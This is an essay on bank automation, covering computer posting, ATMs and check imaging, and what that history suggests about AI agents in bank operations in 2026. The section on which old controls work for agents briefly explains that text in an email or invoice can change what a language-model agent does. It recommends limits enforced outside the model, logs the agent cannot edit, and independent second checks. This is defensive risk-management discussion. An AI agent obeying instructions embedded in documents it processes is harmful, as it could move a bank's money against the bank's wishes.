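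Bank of New York's computer failure was a single, very visible event that put the Federal Reserve's own money at risk, and it led to the quickest response. Within a month the Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, told Congress that the Fed was reviewing its policy on emergency loans. The Federal Reserve Board's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* (1986) came six months after the failure and applied to loans needed because of computer breakdowns.

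### How many jobs computers and controls added

Cleveland Trust, a bank with 78 branches, is a useful case because its new staff can be divided by task. Jancura (1971), in *Automation and the Banking Industry*, reports that computerization eliminated some 400 bookkeeper and proof-clerk jobs there. By 1967 the bank had 40 people in programming and systems, 50 who prepared and balanced input, and about 15 machine operators on each shift. With three shifts, the new staff totaled about 135, equal to 34 percent of the number of jobs eliminated. The equivalent figure for the bank in the earlier example, which had 122 data-processing staff, was 27 percent.

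Input preparation and balancing was the largest of the three groups. By about 1970 the department had grown to 205 people, 51 percent of the 400. But by then it was also processing credit cards and payrolls for customers, so automating checks did not account for all of the growth.

More control work remained in the branches. At the downtown office, 16 "paying clerks" replaced 30 bookkeepers and file clerks. They verified signatures by hand and decided whether the bank should pay each check. Jancura, who was generally impressed by the conversion, found that the work was not quite as good as before. New employees used to start as file clerks and learn the accounts before they became bookkeepers, but the paying clerks had no such introduction. A bank that gives an operations task to agents faces the same difficulty if its reviewers have never done the task.

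For the whole industry, Critchlow and colleagues give the following counts of computer jobs in banking:

| Occupation | 1970 | Projected for 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Keypunch operators | 18,378 | 17,893 |
| Computer operators | 12,564 | 30,296 |
| Programmers | 7,088 | 11,387 |
| Systems analysts | 3,283 | 6,749 |
| Machine repairers | 166 | 483 |
| Total | 41,479 | 66,808 |

The 1970 total includes some jobs that computers did not create. Offices had employed keypunch operators for punched-card machines long before computers, and the keypunch category also included people who ran encoding machines, some of whom did work that proof clerks had done. Without this category, the total is 23,101 jobs.

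The total of 41,479 also leaves out some jobs that computers created. The sites BLS staff visited had 6,150 employees in the five occupations above, 633 EDP managers, and 939 other staff, who probably included control clerks and the librarians who looked after tapes. If banks had the same proportions, they also employed about 4,300 EDP managers and 6,300 of these other staff, which would bring the total to about 52,000.

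Computers had probably added between 23,000 and 52,000 jobs in banking by 1970. The upper figure is rough because the survey covered every industry and gave equal weight to small, medium and large sites. Neither figure includes auditors or the branch staff who handled customers' complaints.

### What supervisors ask of banks that use agents

Bank supervisors had general rules that could cover AI agents before banks had many agents. In guidance from 2011, U.S. regulators asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and compare their output with actual outcomes. Under principles in force since May 2024, British regulators ask for much the same and also expect a named senior manager to be responsible.

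The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires banks to test their systems, report serious incidents and keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's AI Act requires logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that judge a person's creditworthiness. Payment repair and reconciliation are not on its high-risk list. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that explicitly mention AI agents and call for an inventory of AI uses and stricter controls for the riskier ones.

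The situation with AI agents resembles 1965 more than 1974, since the advice exists but a bank can have it without applying it properly. Porter's complaint about the lack of program audits came nine years after the Haskins & Sells guide. In September, Cao (2026) was still urging banks, in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, to work out how much to delegate, what an error would cost and who can intervene.

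An inventory also depends on knowing what to count. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) warns that claims about AI adoption deserve skepticism, partly because there is no clear definition. One bank may list a payment-repair system as a single agent, while another may list each of its steps as a separate agent. Comparing the two inventories would tell a supervisor little about which bank had more to control.

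### Which old controls work for agents

Of the early controls, **limits on authority** transfer best to AI agents. A bank can give an agent its own login, as BNY does, and let it prepare a payment but not release it. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limit, because a language model processes its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so a sentence in an email or an invoice may change what it does. In 1966 only the bank's programmer could alter the overdraft test. A stranger may be able to do something similar to an agent by sending it a document, but a limit that the agent can't change would contain the damage.

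**Separation of duties** transfers less well to AI agents. Banks divide work so that a thief has to find a willing partner, and almost half of the cases in SRI's records involved two people working together. Two agents built on the same model can make the same mistake without colluding, so a person, or at least a different kind of software, has to do the second check.

**Logs** address Porter's point about invisible records, provided that the agent can't edit the logs. A log should record the documents the agent used and each action it took, because the agent's explanation of a decision may not match what it did. Auditors also need a history of changes to the agent's instructions and model version, because a supplier's update can alter the agent's behavior even when nobody at the bank has changed anything.

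Backing up an agent is harder than backing up ERMA was, because a stored copy helps little if the agent itself is at fault. The bank in the 1966 case could still do its overdraft calculations by hand. A department that has shrunk by half through attrition may have nobody left who can do the work at full volume, so a manager's power to switch off the agent is less useful than it seems. Banks could test this by stopping an agent for a day and measuring how much of its work the staff complete.

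The batch total took the least labor of any control in the check system, and it has no good equivalent for much of what agents do. The invented bank with 12 million items a year would have 80,000 batches of 150. At 30 seconds a batch, comparing the totals would take about 670 hours, a third of one employee's year. But, as with checks, a matching total would not reveal that the right amount had gone to the wrong place. Reviewing each item for 10 seconds instead would take about 33,000 hours, or 17 employees, a third of the 50 jobs the bank saved by halving its labor time per item.

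Checking a random 2 percent of the items for a minute each would take only two employees. The bank would learn how often the agent is wrong, but would leave about 98 percent of the mistakes uncorrected.

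## Why bank employment kept growing

While computers were removing bookkeeping jobs, banks as a whole kept adding staff. Federal statisticians counted 764,400 people working in banking in 1964. According to Belitsky and colleagues, commercial banks employed about 949,000 people in 1970 and 1,520,000 in 1984, an increase of 60 percent. The 1964 figure also includes savings banks, so commercial bank employment grew more between 1964 and 1970 than these numbers imply.

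The staffing identity divides this growth into changes in volume and in labor per unit. The BLS measured bank output with an index that combined checking transactions, loans and trust services (managing money for others). Between 1970 and 1983, output grew by 4.7 percent a year and output per hour by 0.8 percent. Hours worked equal output divided by output per hour, so hours grew by roughly the difference, 3.9 percent a year.

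Over the 13 years, output rose about 82 percent, output per hour 11 percent and hours 64 percent. If output had stayed at its 1970 level, the same gain in output per hour would have cut hours by about 10 percent. That reduction is small compared with the cuts in bookkeeping, partly because bookkeeping was only part of a bank's work and partly because of how statisticians measured output.

Most routine jobs had stopped growing in number by the end of the period. Commercial banks' nonsupervisory workforce grew from 823,300 in 1972 to 1,126,200 in 1981, then fell slightly to 1,119,800 in 1984. Belitsky and colleagues attributed much of this decline to computers, terminals and electronic transfers. The number of supervisors and managers, who made up the rest of the staff, roughly doubled from about 206,000 in 1972 to about 400,000 in 1984.

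### Where the volume came from

Banks handled about 40 billion checks in 1984, up from 14 billion in 1961. Many of the additional checks came from people who had not had checking accounts before. Banks offered them "special" accounts with no minimum balance, and federal statisticians attributed the rapid growth in bank employment up to the mid-1960s largely to this business with small depositors.

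Banks also sold new services, some of which existed only because of the computer. A bank that had bought a computer to process checks often had spare time on it, so it prepared payrolls for companies, reconciled their accounts and sent out bills for doctors, druggists and florists. One of the largest banks ran nine computers around the clock, five and a half days a week, with a staff of 739. The computers handled stock transfers, loans and investment studies as well as checks.

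New branches probably added the most jobs. Commercial banks had 21,880 branches in 1970 and 40,913 in 1983, an increase of 87 percent, while the number of banks rose by less than 10 percent. Each branch needed tellers, whose work the check computers had barely changed. In the New York Fed study *Human Resource Needs in the Evolving Financial Sector*, Demsetz estimated that a bank office had about 8.25 tellers in the mid-1980s. At that rate, the 19,000 new branches would have needed about 157,000 tellers, more than a quarter of the jobs commercial banks added between 1970 and 1984.

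Banks opened branches to attract deposits, often from one another. A branch that takes a customer from a bank across the street adds staff to the industry but no deposits. In the identity, the extra staff appear as higher unit labor time because volume has not changed. Belitsky and colleagues reported that a branch network needed more hours per unit of output than a large central bank.

Regulation probably encouraged banks to compete on branch location. Until the 1980s, federal law capped the interest that banks could pay depositors (Morisi 1996, *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology*). When the cap kept a bank from offering a better rate, it could still attract depositors by opening a branch closer to them.

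### Growth that would have come anyway

If cheaper processing had caused the boom in checks, volume should have grown faster once banks had computers. It didn't:

| Average growth a year | 1947–57 | 1957–64 | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 6.0% | 5.5% | 4.7% (1961–84) |
| Branches | 7.0% | 8.7% | 4.9% (1970–83) |
| Employment | 3.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% (1970–84) |

The columns are not perfectly comparable. The first two count only checks the Federal Reserve handled, about a quarter of the total, and cover employment in all banks, while the last counts all checks but covers employment only in commercial banks. Still, checks grew fastest in the decade before ERMA went into use, so most of the later growth probably came from causes already at work, such as rising incomes and the spread of checking accounts.

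Branches are the exception, because their growth sped up just as the first computers arrived. That fits Pantelidou's argument that ERMA let Bank of America open branches without hiring bookkeepers for each one. But the acceleration began when most banks still had no computer, so ERMA can explain only part of it.

Computers may also have allowed volume to grow without driving that growth. A bank that still posted by hand in 1984 would have needed an enormous number of bookkeepers, and it might have charged more for checking accounts or turned small depositors away, which would have slowed the growth in volume. Industry experts told the BLS that employment would have grown even faster without the new equipment, but they seem to have assumed that volume would have been the same either way.

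### When cheaper work leads to more jobs

A saving in labor can raise employment if it lowers the price and customers respond by buying much more. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, worked out how much more they have to buy. He used the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1 percent. He assumed that labor is the only cost and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving:

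price = hourly wage ÷ items per hour

hours worked = items sold ÷ items per hour

Suppose items per hour rise by 1 percent and the wage stays the same. The price then falls by about 1 percent, and the number of items sold rises by about ε percent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Hours worked change by about ε − 1 percent, so employment rises only if ε is greater than one.

Labor is never a bank's only cost. It also pays for machines, buildings and software, and a saving in labor leaves those costs unchanged. If labor makes up a share *s* of the cost, a 1 percent rise in items per hour lowers the price by only *s* percent, and the condition becomes:

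ε > 1 ÷ *s*

If the bank keeps part of the saving as profit, the elasticity has to be higher still:

| Labor's share of cost | Elasticity needed if the bank passes on the whole saving | Elasticity needed if it passes on half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 |

These thresholds are for small changes. For a larger change, suppose labor is 60 percent of the cost and a machine halves the labor needed. The total cost falls by 30 percent, and volume must double to keep everyone employed, which takes an elasticity of about 1.9. Labor is then only 43 percent of the new cost, so the next small saving raises employment only if the elasticity exceeds 2.3, compared with 1.7 at the start. Each round of automation makes it harder for the next one to create jobs. Including the cost of the machine, which this example ignores, would raise the required elasticities further.

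The condition also gives a rough test of how much of the banks' growth came from cheaper work. Between 1970 and 1983, output per hour rose 11 percent and total output rose 82 percent. If labor had been the only cost and banks had passed on all of the saving, prices would have fallen about 10 percent. The elasticity of demand would have to be about 5.8 for that price drop to explain all of the growth in output, which is hard to believe. With an elasticity of one, cheaper work would explain 11 percent growth in output, and the rest would need another cause.

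Bessen also argues that elasticity falls as a product gets cheaper. He explains on VoxEU that a typical adult in the early 19th century had one set of clothes, so cheaper cloth met a large unsatisfied demand. During that century, cotton workers' output per hour rose nearly thirtyfold while cotton consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment in the industry grew. By the mid-20th century, most people had full closets. Employment in the U.S. broadwoven textile industry then fell from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although trade accounts for some of that loss.

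A simple case shows why this happens. Suppose people have many possible uses for a product, and the value they put on each use is spread evenly between nothing and one dollar. They buy it for every use worth more than the price. If labor is the only cost, the labor in each unit is proportional to the price, so total employment is proportional to price × (1 − price):

| Price | Share of possible uses bought | Employment (index) |
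|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | 10% | 9 |
| $0.50 | 50% | 25 |
| $0.10 | 90% | 9 |

Employment rises until the price reaches 50 cents and then falls, even though the technology improves steadily. A forecaster who saw only the rise would conclude that automation creates jobs.

### Cash machines and tellers

The best-known example of automation that did not reduce jobs is the automated teller machine (ATM), which took over tellers' tasks at the front of the bank. American banks introduced card-operated cash dispensers in 1969 and ATMs with more functions in 1971. By the early 1980s, an ATM could reportedly handle 90 percent of the transactions customers made at a teller's window. Banks had about 2,000 machines in 1973, 60,000 in 1984 and 352,000 in 2002. But the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, according to econlife (2015).

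Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gave two reasons for the growth. First, ATMs made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers the average urban branch needed from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks opened more branches to win market share, and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. Second, the tellers' remaining work became more valuable. They handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them other services.

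Bessen's figures do not quite explain the whole result. With 35 percent fewer tellers per branch and 43 percent more branches, the number of tellers in urban branches would have fallen by about 7 percent. Branches would have had to increase by 54 percent to keep the number of tellers level. Tellers outside urban areas, or in credit unions and other institutions, may account for the difference.

The ATM also explains only part of the growth in branches. The economist David Autor noted that deregulation had encouraged this growth by allowing banks to open more branches. Demsetz pointed out that commercial banks were buying savings institutions at the time, so some branches counted as new in the banking statistics had existed for years under another name. She also found that tellers' share of the hours worked in banks fell from about 20 percent to 16 percent over the decade to the mid-1990s,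 a larger drop than in their share of the jobs, which suggests that more of them were working part-time.

Teller jobs grew much faster before ATMs became common. The University of Michigan puts the number of tellers in 1970 at just under 300,000. Combined with econlife's figures, that implies growth of about 3.5 percent a year up to 1985 and 0.3 percent a year from then until 2002. The sources may count tellers differently, and the branch boom was also slowing. But ATMs could have prevented much hiring without reducing the number of tellers, much as computers did in the offices Weinberg studied.

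Teller jobs later fell sharply. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, accepts Bessen's account for the period up to about 2010. In extracts published by the investment firm Marcellus, he argues that the ATM made tellers more productive in branches that people still visited, whereas mobile banking removed the reason to visit. Bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30 percent. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025.

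Oks also cites Bank of America's total staff, which fell from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. This is weaker evidence, because the bank was winding down the troubled mortgage business it had bought in 2008, and many of the people who left had jobs unrelated to branches. Branches may also have closed because very low interest rates after the financial crisis made deposits less valuable. But those rates ended in 2022, so if they were the main cause, closures should have slowed since then.

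Both accounts are compatible with the elasticity condition. The ATM lowered the cost of a branch, so banks wanted more branches. The phone gave customers an alternative to branches, so demand for branches fell at every price. No one could have predicted this drop from the ATM's effect on costs.

### The decline from the late 1980s

Employment at commercial banks as a whole stopped growing in the late 1980s and then fell, well before the smartphone. Morisi wrote in 1996 that the industry was managing growing assets with fewer workers. She thought ATMs might have contributed, but she gave more weight to bank failures and mergers. After the interest caps ended, banks competed on rates, and failures and mergers increased.

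A merger can cut jobs without any new technology, because the combined bank needs only one head office and may close one of two branches on the same street. But two processing centers are much easier to combine if one computer system can handle both banks' accounts. Cabot Bank avoided layoffs in its deposit department while it was buying other banks, but those banks must have had people doing the same work. Cabot's staffing records would not show what happened to those people.

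Mergers and computers probably caused some of the job losses together, so no calculation can assign those losses to only one of them. Comparing merged banks to similar banks that used the same technology but stayed independent would at least show how many job losses the mergers added.

### Which operations work could grow with agents

Making work cheaper can create jobs only if people then want more of it, and demand for much of the work that banks now give to agents barely depends on its cost. Clients won't send more badly addressed payments just because BNY can repair them cheaply. The elasticity of demand for this work is close to zero, so cutting the labor time per unit reduces staff by nearly the same percentage, unless the number of payments grows.

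| Work | What determines its volume | Could a lower cost raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment repair | Number of payments and quality of clients' data | Hardly |
| Sanctions alerts | Payments, official lists and how strictly the bank matches names | Only if the bank chooses to screen more widely |
| Reconciliation reports | How many clients will pay for one, and how often | Yes |
| Vetting new clients | Applications, and which clients are worth the cost | Yes, especially among small businesses |
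| Audit checks | The standards of the bank and its supervisors | Yes, but no customer pays for them |

Scotiabank's reconciliation reports are the most promising case. Each took up to 20 hours, so the bank could probably offer them only to large clients, or only occasionally. If an agent cut the labor to five hours, and labor had been 80 percent of the cost, the cost of a report would fall by 60 percent and the bank would need to sell four times as many to keep the same staff. That would require a demand elasticity of about 1.5, which seems possible for a service that few clients can now afford, though nobody outside the bank knows.

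Some of a bank's new volume would also come from its rivals. A custody bank that offers faster reconciliation may win clients from its competitors, as the branches of the 1970s did, and its staff may then grow while employment across the industry shrinks. A forecaster who studies only the banks that deploy agents most successfully will tend to miss the job losses at other banks.

The comparison with the 1970s is weakest for the work created when banks expand. Banks that processed checks with fewer clerks hired people for their new branches because no machine could do a teller's job. If agents can handle several kinds of office work, a bank that adds a new service may give much of that work to agents too. Volume could then grow quickly without the hiring that came with it fifty years ago.

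### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

A bank can also misjudge the volume of work in the short run. In June 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The next month the bank announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them because of the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported.

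The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's employees, said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized and let the 45 employees keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payment. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations."

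That statement does not mention call volumes. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, reports that the bank had to concede calls had risen. The most likely explanation is that the bank forecast call volumes badly, but the most specific account comes from the union that won the dispute, and the reports give no weekly call totals.

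The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. The bot may have handled 2,000 calls a week that would otherwise have reached a person, while total calls rose by more than 2,000 a week for other reasons. The bot may also have added to the total because callers it misunderstood rang back. The bank could check this by counting repeat calls.

The 2,000 calls would not have justified 45 job cuts by themselves, even if total volume had stayed level. To fill 45 jobs at 38 hours a week, each call would have had to take 51 minutes. If a call takes six minutes, 2,000 calls are 200 hours of work, or about five full-time jobs. The bank may have expected the bot to shorten the remaining calls as well. Cutting 45 of its roughly 2,400 contact center jobs required saving only about 2 percent of staff time. But a 2 percent increase in calls would have canceled that saving, and call volume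 can easily change by that much from one month to the next.

Despite the reversal, the bank cut jobs elsewhere. By September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts that year, many of them in technology (Information Age, *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*, 2026). The bank said that more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. In November a parliamentary committee prepared to question the heads of Australia's four largest banks, which had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025 (The Queenslander, *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts*, 2026).

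The committee's chair, Ed Husic, accused the banks of sending the work overseas. *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts, apologises for 'error'* (Chalmers, 2025) reports that the bank's chief executive had said in 2025 that it had recently hired about 2,000 people, many of them in India. Moving a job to India and giving it to an agent both reduce a bank's Australian headcount, but moving it does not by itself reduce the hours of human work per item. Estimating how much human work agents save would require the number of staff the bank has worldwide in each kind of work, including its contractors' employees.

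## How long adoption took

The number of jobs a machine affects in any year depends on how many banks use it that year. Nine years passed between SRI's first report to Bank of America and the first ERMA in regular use, and other banks took most of the 1960s to follow.

### From a report to a working machine

In September 1950 SRI told Bank of America that it could build an automatic bookkeeping system. The bank paid $15,000 for six months of study and design, then another $5,000 the next spring, and SRI issued its feasibility study in May 1951. Manufacturers of business equipment still didn't want to invest, so the bank had SRI build a demonstration system under an $875,000 contract with a deadline of January 1952, according to SRI. The public first saw the machine in September 1955, more than three and a half years after that deadline.

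Daily use began four years after the demonstration. Bank of America chose General Electric as the manufacturer in April 1956. That fall, engineers ran what SRI calls the true test of ERMA, using the prototype for three months to process a real branch's accounts alongside the bank's own record-keeping.

General Electric's sales manager objected that the prototype had fixed programs, so a bank could not use it for any other work, according to an account that SMECC reproduces. Instead of copying the prototype, the company designed a more general computer that used transistors rather than vacuum tubes and had parts that a smaller bank could leave out. The first one went into operation on September 14, 1959, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*.

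Bank of America had ordered 36 systems for $30 million, or about $15 for each of its two million checking accounts. It installed 32 more machines over the next two years, and by 1966 its centers served all but 21 of its 900 branches. Even the bank that had paid for the invention took seven years from the first installation to reach nearly all its branches.

### Which banks had computers

In 1962 the Federal Reserve Board surveyed banks with at least $25 million in deposits and found that 344 of 974, or 35 percent, owned or rented a computer system. By the mid-1960s more than 500 banks had computers or had ordered them. This rapid adoption, over three to seven years, was concentrated in large banks. The country had about 14,300 banks in 1964, so 500 was only about 3.5 percent of the total. Most banks with $100 million or more in deposits already used computers, while small banks were more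 likely to buy electronic bookkeeping machines known as tronics.

A bank without its own computer could pay a larger bank or a service bureau to process its accounts. At the end of 1964, a quarter of the banks that used computers, including those that paid for the service, had automated their savings accounts. That quarter made up less than 4 percent of all banks, so at most 16 percent of banks, or about 2,300, used a computer in any way. If the true number was close to 2,300, most of them were using someone else's computer.

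Savings accounts lagged partly because many banks gave them a low priority. Savings accounts probably had fewer transactions than checking accounts, so a computer would have saved less labor. State law was another obstacle. Banks wanted to drop the passbook, the booklet in which a teller recorded each deposit and withdrawal, but 15 states still required one for savings accounts.

### A standard that spread faster than the machines

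The magnetic line on checks spread much faster than the computers that read it. In 1956 a committee of the American Bankers Association chose magnetic ink character recognition (MICR) as the standard for all banks. In February 1961, 19.5 percent of the checks the Federal Reserve handled had a preprinted magnetic routing number. Four years later, when the Federal Reserve handled 16 million checks a day, the share was 92.3 percent, and by 1967 it was 98 percent, according to *Highways of Commerce*, Medley's history of the Federal Reserve's role in payments.

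A bank could adopt the standard by ordering its checks from the printer in a new form. It did not need a computer, and the Federal Reserve pointed out that even banks without sorting machines would collect their money sooner. Each bank that printed the line also made every other bank's sorters more useful. Buying the sorters was harder. When the Boston Fed tested the new equipment in 1960, its 1922 building had no elevator or stairwell large enough, so workers took out the third-floor windows and lifted the machine in with a crane.

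Machines took over reading the routing number in less than ten years, but people still had to key the amount. In the mid-1960s the Federal Reserve was urging the first bank to receive each check to key its amount, and proof operators were still keying amounts in the 1980s. After forty years, Cabot Bank's software could read only a little over half of them.

### The checkless society

By the mid-1960s some bankers expected checks to disappear. George Mitchell, a governor of the Federal Reserve, told the American Economic Association in 1965 that check use "as we know it" would largely vanish within a few years. He imagined 250 computer centers settling payments between them, with wages arriving electronically and computers paying bills. Dale Reistad, who led the American Bankers Association's work on automation, described a similar system in 1967 but thought the full change would take at least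 a generation. Other experts expected it by the early 1980s.

The Federal Reserve's payment counts in *Recent Payment Trends in the United States* (2007) show the outcome. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | Checks (billions) | Electronic payments (billions) | Checks as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 23.0 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 1979 | 32.8 | 5.5 | 86% |
| 1995 | 49.5 | 14.7 | 77% |
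| 2000 | 41.9 | 30.6 | 58% |
| 2003 | 37.3 | 44.1 | 46% |
| 2006 | 30.5 | 62.8 | 33% |

Check use peaked in the mid-1990s, about three decades after Mitchell's speech, though the exact year is unknown. Americans were then writing more than twice as many checks as in 1971. Even in 2018 they wrote more than the 14 billion of 1961. Digital Transactions' *New Fed Data Underscores How Far Electronic Payments Have Eaten Into Checks* puts the 2018 total at 16 billion.

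Mitchell was right about the direction of change. The check's share of payments was already falling in the 1970s, but the number of checks kept rising for another twenty years because people were making far more payments of every kind. The need for check clerks depended on the number of checks, so a forecaster who correctly predicted the falling share could still have been badly wrong about how many clerks banks would need.

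Electronic payment spread sooner where one large organization could decide for everyone. In 1975 the Air Force began paying some 270,000 people by direct deposit. Shops, landlords and the recipients' friends did not have to do anything differently. A check could go to anybody, and replacing it required both the payer and the recipient to change.

### Why the paper stayed

The Boston Fed's *While More People Are Paying Electronically* lists several reasons why checks lasted. People knew and trusted them, and a check writer kept the use of the money until the check cleared. Banks made a profit on checks, and with so many banks it was hard to agree on a replacement.

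Bankers also expected customers to want their paid checks back. Alice Rivlin of the Federal Reserve said in 1998 that for many people, something not on paper in a drawer "isn't real." But when banks tested this, customers were less reluctant to give up their checks than bankers had feared. Medley quotes the head of a Virginia community bank that began sending pictures of checks instead. The bank lost two customers out of 6,000 accounts, and one came back.

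The legal obstacle was harder to remove. A bank could collect on an electronic image only if it had an agreement with the bank that would pay the check. Without one, it did not receive final payment until the paper arrived. The number of agreements needed grows much faster than the number of banks:

agreements = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

If each pair of banks needed its own agreement, 100 banks would need 4,950. Clearinghouses could cover a group of banks with one set of rules, so the real number was smaller, but if even one bank was reluctant, every check drawn on it still had to move on paper.

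After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government grounded the aircraft that carried checks between processing centers. The Federal Reserve moved about 75 percent of its usual volume by road, which added 12 to 24 hours. It still credited banks for the checks, so the money it had advanced before collecting rose from around $700 million on an average day to more than $47 billion. The disruption gave Congress a clear reason to consider a change in the law that the Federal Reserve had proposed earlier that year.

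Even so, the law took two more years. AirNet Systems, a company that flew checks around the country, opposed the bill, as did some consumer groups that worried about fraud and privacy. The House passed it 405 to 0 in June 2003, but it stayed in a conference committee until the Federal Reserve agreed to publish its costs of transporting checks, as AirNet had demanded. President Bush signed the Check Clearing for the 21st Century Act, or Check 21, that October, and it took effect in 2004.

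Check 21 let a bank stop the paper check and send an image instead. Other banks did not have to accept images, but the sender no longer needed their consent to stop the paper, because it could supply a printed substitute with the same legal force as the original. By 2010 nearly all checks between banks were clearing electronically, and the Federal Reserve had cut its paper-check offices from 45 to one. The Fed's staff hours on paper checks fell 48 percent between 2001 and the end of 2007, and it eventually cut 5,000 jobs.

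### Three clocks

Forecasts of adoption often go wrong because "when" can mean the date the technology works, the date firms install it, or the date the work changes. It helps to estimate each date separately.

| | Technology works | Firms install it | Work changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer posting | Demonstration in 1955, regular use in 1959 | Most large banks by the mid-1960s | One bank cut its bookkeepers by 75% within 18 months of starting conversion |
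| Check images | In use at Cabot Bank in the mid-1990s | Nearly all checks between banks by 2010 | The Federal Reserve had one paper-check office left in 2010 |
| AI agents in operations | Narrow tasks such as address repair by 2025 | Most large banks have at least a pilot in 2026 | Few measurements so far |

Computerized posting and imaging were delayed at different stages. Posting took a long time to get working, but it changed jobs quickly once a bank converted, because each bank could decide alone. Imaging worked a decade before most of the paper disappeared, because banks had to change together. Mitchell saw in 1965 that computers could settle payments, and he seems to have assumed that installation and new habits would follow at nearly the same speed.

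### What the 2026 surveys count

The newest large survey is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives its main results. Of the 105 firms that answered the questions on agents, 80 percent had deployed them and 14 percent planned to within a year. But only 46 percent had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement. At most 9 percent expected to let agents make payments, execute trades or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year.

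Other surveys give very different answers:

| Survey | Piloting | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, U.S. banks, spring 2026 | 51% | 39% |
| American Banker for SoundHound AI, banking leaders | 33% | 18% |
| Bank of England and FCA, UK financial firms, 2026 | not given | 80% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, financial firms, 2026 | not given | 62% |

Much of the difference between these figures comes from what each survey counted. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) reached 39 percent by combining banks that were scaling agents across several functions with banks coordinating multiple agents across workflows. The UK figure also includes firms whose agents only support a person's decision, and the most common agents there were for coding and general office productivity. A bank could therefore be counted in the 80 percent without using any agents in payments.

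The word "autonomy" is similarly hard to compare across surveys. According to Banking Dive, 93 percent of the firms with agents in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey gave them autonomy, or 58 percent of all firms surveyed. That is close to the 46 percent of UK firms whose agents act within fixed rules and far from the 2 percent with broad autonomy, so firms in the two surveys may be using agents in much the same way.

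KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of U.S. organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, only some of them from banks. If 40 were from banks, the margin of error on the 39 percent would be about 15 points. Like the Federal Reserve's 1962 survey, KPMG's leaves out small banks, which are most of the banks in the country. A company that sells AI sponsored the American Banker survey described in EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI*.

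Some of the reported growth is too fast to be the kind of installation that mattered for ERMA, in which a company rebuilds a process. CIO Dive reported that in KPMG's surveys of large U.S. companies in all industries, the share deploying agents rose from 11 percent to 33 percent in a single quarter of 2025 and passed 40 percent in the next. Few companies can rebuild a process in three months. Probably many were counting a small tool they had switched on in software they already used, or the mix of respondents had changed.

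There is less sign that the work itself has changed. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The survey covered all industries and all kinds of AI, and most of those three years came before firms had useful agents, so it can't rule out a recent change in bank operations. In July 2026, KPMG's head of U.S. banking was still describing work with banks to sort roles into those for people, agents or both, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026).

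### Reasons for a faster spread

Banks can install an AI agent without altering their buildings. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 53 percent of firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, yet they reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. Some may have overrated their maturity, but adopting AI clearly costs far less to start than building a machine room did. Four of the five most common uses were in the back office.

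Many banks in the 1960s rented computing from neighboring banks, so renting AI agents is less of a change than it seems. But a supplier can now improve its product for all customers at once, whereas General Electric had to deliver each machine.

The models are also improving quickly. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Mythos model is often better than people at hacking. A bank that waits a year today can expect a noticeably better agent, whereas ERMA's designers worked for nine years on a machine that did one job.

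But a 50% success rate is too low for payment repair, and Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Rapid improvement can also delay adoption. If a bank's risk staff need six months to test a model and the supplier replaces it every six months, the bank must either run an old version or keep repeating the tests. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), an abstract of a Bank of England document, identifies cautious risk departments and traditional model validation methods as current causes of delay.

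### Reasons for a similar delay

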